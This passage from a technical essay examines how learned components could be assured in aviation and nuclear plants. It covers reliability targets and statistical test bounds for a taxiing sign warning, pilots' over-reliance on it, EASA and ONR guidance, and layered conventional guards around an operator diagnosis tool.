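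Pilots are already supposed to watch for these signs, so the safety assessment treats the warning as extra protection and rates its failure as minor. Minor failures may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the parts of the system and assuming two signs per flight, Pai requires the learned component to miss a sign in fewer than 1 in 5,000 taxi operations.

The component does not rely on a single image. It examines 12 in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least 6 of them. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability that the component fails to confirm it is

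P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m from 7 to 12,

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. This probability reaches 1 in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore sets the limit for p at 0.1, which brings the probability down to about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could apparently support a very dependable warning.

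This result depends heavily on errors being independent from one image to the next. In the example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the component must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, and the pilot takes 3 seconds to react. With maximum braking, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop after the warning. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. The aircraft moves less than 2 metres between images, so if glare or dirt hides the sign in one, it will probably hide it in the next.

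Suppose 1 sign in 100 is so dirty that the network misses it in 90% of images, while it misses the others in 9.2%. The average is still 10%, so the network meets its requirement. But the component would leave almost every dirty sign unconfirmed, and so fail on about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the limit. An average over all images doesn't show this, as in the stop-sign example from AMLAS, so testers should count whole approaches to a sign rather than individual images.

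The formula also seems to understate how much the network would have to improve to meet a stricter limit. If regulators rated a failure of the warning as major, the limit would become 100 times stricter, but under the formula the network would only have to halve its miss rate per image, from 12.4% to about 6.2%.

Pai works out requirements only for misses and assumes that nothing else in view looks like a no-entry sign. A safety case would also need a limit on false alarms.

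Pai's example covers only requirements. It does not test a network against them or try the warning out on pilots, and the system is an illustration, not a product seeking approval. Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025. In an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois suggested that the first applications might be warnings that an aircraft is about to overrun the runway, followed by traffic detection. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance for pilots and controllers as something people were exploring, and named no approved system.

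### Learning assurance

EASA calls its approach to developing and checking a model "learning assurance". Its stages are much like those of AMLAS. The developer starts with the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the model must handle. For the no-entry warning, this would include distance, viewing angle, light, weather, and how worn or dirty the signs may be. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, this description partly replaces the usual tracing of software to its requirements. An engineer can at least check whether an input was within the declared conditions.

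The description must also include the demand profile, which in this case is how often signs are dirty or badly lit. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, notes that developers have no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use for this work.

The operational design domain determines what data the developer needs. For the warning, the developer would need footage of signs, including dirty ones, at many airports, taken from a moving aircraft at different distances. Someone would also have to check the labels on images in which the sign is barely visible.

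As in AMLAS, the developer needs separate datasets for training the network, comparing versions and verifying the trained model. All images of the same sign, and preferably all images from the same airport, should be in the same dataset. The tests should cover glare, rain and other disturbances within the declared conditions.

Engineers then convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and have to verify this implemented model separately, as in the last stage of AMLAS. The joint research project *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* examined whether graphics processors, the chips that commonly run neural networks, could comply with EASA's guidance for aircraft hardware, and identified several challenges.

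### Why good test results may not generalise

A network generalises if it performs well on inputs it has never seen. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far a test result can be from the true error rate. If a tester draws n independent images from the demand profile and runs a fixed network on them,

P(|true error − test error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Here ε is the largest gap the tester will tolerate. Pai chooses 0.012, half the difference between the 0.124 at which the warning would just meet its limit and the required 0.1. To keep the probability of a larger gap at or below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs

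n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²),

which comes to 26,393 images. This is a lot, but feasible, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. The difficulty is that the images must be independent. If only one image from each approach to a sign counts, the tester needs 26,393 approaches, or about 13,000 flights with two signs each.

Pai suggests that the same calculation can also determine the size of the training set. That is a mistake, because the inequality requires a network that was fixed before anyone looked at the data, and training selects the network that fits the training data well. A valid bound has to cover every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, the probability that at least one has a gap larger than ε is at most

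2N e^(−2nε²).

When N is small, the extra factor adds relatively few images. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 versions by test-set score needs about 50,400 test images instead of 26,393. But a network with only a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms, so with the same ε the bound requires 77 billion training images.

With a more realistic 100,000 training images, the bound guarantees only that the gap is at most about 10.5. This is useless, because error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. The network may still generalise well, as large networks often do, and researchers have found tighter bounds that take account of more than the number of possible networks. But a developer can't use this simple bound to show that low training error will carry over to real flights, so independent test data are very important.

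Even a perfect bound would not cover distribution shift, such as snow on the signs at a new airport. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning, to find practical methods for problems like these. The project dealt with generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative.

### When pilots come to depend on advice

The limit for the warning is lenient because pilots are expected to find the signs themselves. Kläs and colleagues' argument for looser targets applies here, since aircraft already taxi without the warning. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA also wants its proposal to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

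The argument is weaker if pilots look less carefully once they have the warning. Suppose pilots without the warning overlook 1 sign in 1,000. The table shows how often the pilot and the warning would both miss a sign if their misses were independent.

| Pilots overlook | Warning misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | No warning installed | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 million |
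| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the third row, pilots have become a hundred times less attentive to signs, but they are still much safer with the warning than without it. In the fourth row, the warning also performs as badly as in the example with dirty signs, and its benefit disappears. The true result would probably be worse, because a dirty sign is also hard for the pilot to see. A lower assurance level is therefore risky when developers are unsure about both the model's performance and the pilots' behaviour.

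Dependence can also slow pilots' reactions. If a pilot who is no longer watching for signs takes 4 seconds to react instead of 3, the aircraft travels another 15 metres before braking. That would leave only about 3 metres, or 0.2 seconds, to detect the sign, so a warning that met its original requirements would usually come too late.

EASA addresses dependence on AI mainly through human-factors requirements. It accepts that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person to have a clear and workable role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. It also suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides on the November 2025 proposal, shows that the agency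 has moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives. This seems right, since engineers can test for over-reliance in a simulator. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want similar safeguards, including training that preserves pilots' core skills (*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, 2025).

However, training and good design do not guarantee that pilots will keep checking. If they stop, the reason for the minor rating no longer holds, and the rating should change. EASA's principle that assurance effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system would support this change. That reliance is hard to measure. A short trial with pilots new to the system would probably underestimate it. A better test would take pilots who have used the warning for months, make the warning fail silently in a simulator, and count how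 many still stop in time. The industry committee's report on human factors was not due until the end of 2026, according to EUROCAE.

The latest concept paper also includes a proposal that could make dependence more of a problem. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The proposal makes sense because a helpful system should not face stricter rules than its risks justify, but a benefit measured soon after installation may shrink as pilots adapt. The concept paper also lets developers collect data in "shadow operations" by running the AI during real flights. If pilots do not see its output, developers can measure how often the model is right, but not whether pilots would still look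 for the signs themselves.

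## Limiting what depends on the learned component in nuclear plants

It is acceptable for the no-entry warning to fail fairly often because a pilot is also watching for signs. Some safety engineers want similar safeguards around every learned component, so that little depends on the component itself. Nuclear plants are a good case for examining this idea because reactors already have layers of conventional protection.

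A hypothetical control-room tool helps operators find the leak when a pressurised water reactor is losing coolant. The reactor has shut down automatically and pumps are adding emergency cooling water, but dozens of alarms are sounding. The tool reads several hundred sensors, ranks the likely causes and suggests a next step from a fixed list, but the operators decide what to do. The tool might suggest isolating a pipe, or reducing the emergency cooling, which operators eventually have to do because too much water can also damage the plant. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the milder example of alerting an operator that safety systems may be under stress.

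### Which British principles come under strain

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for ONR, sorts uses of AI into information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. The ranked list of causes is information, and the suggested step is advice. Operators can usually check information against another source, but it is harder to foresee what a tool might advise, or why. Information can still mislead, because a list that omits the true cause still looks complete.

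British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the plant's operating company, which must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The 2021 study found that ONR's safety assessment principles are strong, but that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation before anyone can apply it to machine learning.

That guidance calls for two kinds of justification for a computer-based safety system. The first is production excellence, which is evidence that the developers worked to a high standard from specification to commissioning. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which other people assess the finished system. Adelard finds that machine learning makes both harder to provide. Good development practice gives confidence because each stage prevents faults or removes earlier ones, but nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour back to design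 decisions. Independent assessors are mostly limited to testing the model from outside. They can test ordinary software at its boundary values because its behaviour between them is predictable, but a learned model can fail far from any boundary.

Adelard concludes that a learned component currently cannot reach the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The operating company can still argue that the plant tolerates wrong output, that something else will catch it, or that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The company may need a different argument for each hazard.

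The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024 on developing AI for nuclear use. It classifies applications by the AI's autonomy and the consequences of failure. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the regulators warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, so that "the human is no longer an effective backup". They suggest conventional software as a guardrail, better training, and alarms for questionable performance. They also want plants to keep guarding against complacency throughout the system's use.

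### What the regulatory sandboxes found

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for approval. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) reports that a first pilot recommended introducing AI in phases and stating its benefits over traditional technology. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the second, which covered reading weld radiographs and sorting nuclear waste. The participants drafted parts of mock safety cases around three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will meet them in future.

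They found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with British regulation. This is mildly encouraging, but it comes from discussions of mock cases, and ONR (2026) stresses that it is not a formal regulatory position. Both uses also involved frozen models with a single task. A person can recheck a defect reported on a radiograph much more easily than a diagnosis made while a reactor is losing water. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that came closer to the operator tool, with a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

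ONR also reports that research it commissioned found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But ONR now sees signs that a suitable system design could make some applications safe enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency was still preparing its document on the safety and security implications of AI when ONR wrote.

### The dependability perspective

The fullest argument for relying on the design of the whole system comes from Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, which they revised in June 2025. Its main steps are:

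1. High confidence in a component requires understanding how it works as well as testing it.
2. Nobody can understand a learned component well enough.
3. Trust should therefore rest on simpler guards around the component, in several layers, so that no single failure causes an accident.

The first step comes from conventional safety engineering, where the target is often less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets that target, so engineers also rely on knowing nearly everything about how the system works and how it can fail. This step is weaker when the target is modest. If the operator tool is allowed to be wrong about 1 fault in 100, then 299 suitable trials without an error would support that target, whether or not anyone understood the model.

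Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and that the model's inner workings are opaque. Simple models are less opaque, so a plant could choose a small decision tree and accept somewhat worse advice.

Bloomfield and Rushby base the third step on three ways of making a system dependable, which are avoiding faults, tolerating them, and managing the failures that result. They think the first two steps rule out avoidance as the main strategy for AI, and failure management does not suit accidents that must never happen. The remaining strategy is tolerance, which works only if the safety requirements are clear enough for a guard to recognise a violation. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

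Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) put the conclusion more bluntly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urging engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. Adelard reaches a similar view, but its support is not fully independent because Bloomfield was also an author of the 2021 study for ONR.

### Guards for the operator tool

A first guard could check whether the advice is physically plausible. Suppose pumps add 12 kilograms of water a second to the reactor's cooling circuit, a drain line removes 4, and the amount in the circuit falls by 2 kilograms a second. The leak must then be

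12 − 4 + 2 = 10 kilograms a second.

A few lines of conventional code can reject the tool's diagnosis if it implies a leak of 3. However, this check does not identify which pipe is leaking, so a diagnosis with the right leak rate but the wrong pipe would pass.

A second guard could monitor the inputs and block the tool's output when readings are missing, contradictory or outside the range of its training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on automatic detection of unfamiliar data, because the detector depends on the same training data as the model. It also warns against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability. In a control room, readings during a serious fault are unusual by nature, so a strict monitor would block the output when the operators most want it. Loosening the monitor would allow output based on readings outside the range of the training data.

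The plant should also keep a conventional alarm with its own sensors that sounds when the coolant is close to boiling, regardless of the tool's output. Finally, the written procedures can limit the harm from a wrong suggestion. If the tool affects only the order in which operators check the pipes, a wrong suggestion delays them by the few minutes they spend on the wrong pipe, which is safe as long as they have that time to spare.

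These invented figures show how the layers combine, and what happens if their failures are linked:

| | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is dangerously wrong | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Plausibility check misses it | 20% | 20% |
| Operators then accept it | 20% | 70% |
| Automatic protection then fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidents per million faults | 0.8 | 2.8 |

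The second column is more realistic because the plausibility check removes absurd advice and leaves the operators with the convincing errors. Even so, almost all of the safety comes from the automatic protection. If the tool were wrong in 1 fault out of 10, there would be 14 accidents per million faults, so the case for the plant's safety needs only a weak assumption about the tool, which is the main attraction of Bloomfield and Rushby's approach.

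The calculation no longer holds if operators can switch off the protection on the tool's advice. Without the last layer, the second column gives 2,800 accidents per million faults. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because a level reading misled them about how much water the reactor held. Bloomfield and Rushby list that accident among failures that arise from unexpected interactions between parts of a system. A guard that monitors only the learned component would not prevent such failures.

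### When a person counts as a guard

The table credits the operators with rejecting 30% of the convincing errors. A safety case has to justify that figure, which depends on the operators' independence, time, information and competence.

Operators who see the advice first may look mainly for readings that confirm it. One remedy is to have them record their own diagnosis before they see the advice. Intensive care physicians did this in a simulated ward and stopped 83% of unsafe advice. When a fault develops quickly, having a second operator work from the instruments without seeing the tool's advice may be more practical.

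Operators can't guard against bad advice if they don't have time to check it. If they must act within 10 minutes of the first alarm, and the advice arrives after 3 minutes and takes 8 to check, they can only follow it or ignore it. Adelard makes the same point about safety drivers in autonomous cars, who must recognise that the car is driving unsafely in time to stop it.

The operators also need information that does not come through the tool, such as readings from separate pressure, level and radiation gauges. The tool's explanations are a poor substitute for these readings. Adelard considers current AI unable to explain its output meaningfully, and notes that a wrong but plausible answer may show no sign of error.

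Adelard expects operators to be able to do the task by hand or with conventional tools. This conflicts with one of the commercial reasons for buying AI, which is to employ less skilled, cheaper staff. Skilled operators may also get out of practice. ONR's sandbox participants thought safety cases should cover this loss of skills, especially where a person makes the final decision or where safety depends on people when the AI is unavailable.

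A plant can measure how reliably its operators catch wrong advice by presenting them with some in a training simulator. If 20 out of 20 crews rejected a particular wrong suggestion, the plant could conclude with 95% confidence that the rejection rate is at least 86%. This figure would apply only to errors of that kind under similar time pressure and, like other simulator results, would probably be optimistic.

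Unless someone has shown that operators can catch the learned component's errors, the operators mainly serve to take the blame for them. Adelard cites work that calls a person in this position a "liability sink".

### One claim and its defeaters in Assurance 2.0

The guards need a safety case of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Assurance 2.0, their more rigorous version of the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The people who write the case state every inference explicitly, including why the supporting claims are enough. They and the reviewers search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. They then judge whether any remaining doubt could change the decision to use the system.

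Here is how this might work for one claim about the operator tool:

**Claim.** The operators will not see advice to reduce emergency cooling while water leaving the core is boiling.

**Inference.** A conventional unit calculates a margin by subtracting the measured water temperature from the boiling point at the measured pressure. It shows the advice only if the margin is more than 20°C. Water that far below its boiling point is not boiling, so the claim holds if the unit works and the measurements are accurate enough.

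**Evidence.** Engineers have verified the unit's code and tested it on simulated faults.

The inference refers to the measurements, so a reviewer knows to ask about them. Suppose the true pressure is 70 bar and the water is at its boiling point for that pressure, 286°C. If the only pressure sensor wrongly reads 100 bar, the unit uses a boiling point of 311°C, calculates a margin of 25°C and displays the advice. The wrong reading is a defeater that no test with correct readings would have revealed.

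The engineers could install three pressure sensors and use the lowest reading, so that one sensor reading too high does no harm. However, one sensor reading too low can then hide good advice.

The reviewer might answer that hot steam from the leak could make all three sensors read high together. The engineers would then need evidence of how large this shared error could be. If tests in steam show that the error stays below 10 bar, the calculated boiling point is at most about 9°C too high in this example, and the 20°C threshold is large enough to allow for that. The engineers would have to repeat the calculation for other pressures and examine the temperature sensors in the same way.

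Another possible defeater is that the tool could suggest a different action with the same effect, such as opening a valve that lets water out. Engineers can manage this by checking every item on the fixed list of suggestions and deciding which ones the guard should hide. They could not check every possible output of a language model that writes its advice freely.

The judgement of confidence then concerns the remaining doubts, such as whether a steam leak could be worse than the ones in the sensor tests. If such a leak is credible, the engineers need a higher threshold or a narrower claim. The argument does not depend on the accuracy of the learned component, so the developer could replace the model without having to re-examine the argument, provided the list of suggestions and the guard stay the same.

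### How much weight component evidence can carry

Adelard notes that bounding an AI's output cannot justify using it, because a random number generator within the same bounds would be just as safe. Since the guard works independently of the model, the operating company needs separate evidence about the model to show that the tool is worth having.

Supporters of the opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, claim credit for the learned component itself, based on careful training, testing and analysis. There are precedents for this. Under ENIQ's method, a qualified model can be relied on for inspection data that no analyst looks at, and ONR's sandbox drew on AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for the component. Evidence about the component is also relevant to the guards, because operators will learn to ignore a tool that is often wrong, and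 they may need the time they spend on its false leads.

In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that making AI trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and usually provides little credible assurance. They are more accommodating in the longer report, where they describe a spectrum along which a safety case can take more or less credit for the component. They accept there that both perspectives have merit when applied well.

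The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because much depends on the failure probability that the safety case needs. Component evidence can plausibly support a failure probability of 1 in 100 for a frozen model with a narrow task, but not 1 in a million. For the operator tool, even 1 in 100 would take some effort to justify. Serious faults are rare, so the trials would have to come from a simulator. If the same simulator produced the training data, the tool could pass all 299 trials by learning the simulator's mistakes.

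### When no simple rule gives the answer

Guards are hardest to build where the advice would be most valuable. As Adelard points out, if conventional software could find the right answer for every input, the plant would use that software instead. Operators would want the tool for faults such as a leak in an unexpected place, with two failed sensors and confusing alarms. No simple rule will confirm the tool's diagnosis of such a fault, and the operators may be unable to confirm it either.

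A proposed step is sometimes easier to check than to find, so a conventional simulation could test it before the operators act and predict whether the core would stay covered with water. Adelard suggests trials of this kind on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. However, the simulation has to start from the plant's present state, including where the leak is. If it takes that from the tool's diagnosis, it will repeat any mistake in it. The engineers could instead run the simulation for every leak location that fits the readings and allow only steps that are safe for all of them. This check would be much stronger, but it might reject every useful step.

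A second learned model could also serve as the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this where a guard has to interpret a complex scene, provided the second model differs from the first and is itself protected by simpler guards. But two models trained on the same few records of real faults would probably fail on the same unfamiliar fault, much as a person reading a scan and a computer aid can both miss a faint cancer.

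The operating company could also let the tool choose only among steps that are all safe. A wrong choice then delays the crew, so the tool is worth using if it saves more time than it wastes. Simulator crews could measure this by working through the same faults with and without the tool. For steps that could make an accident worse, the company would have to rely on evidence about the model itself or leave them out of the tool's list.
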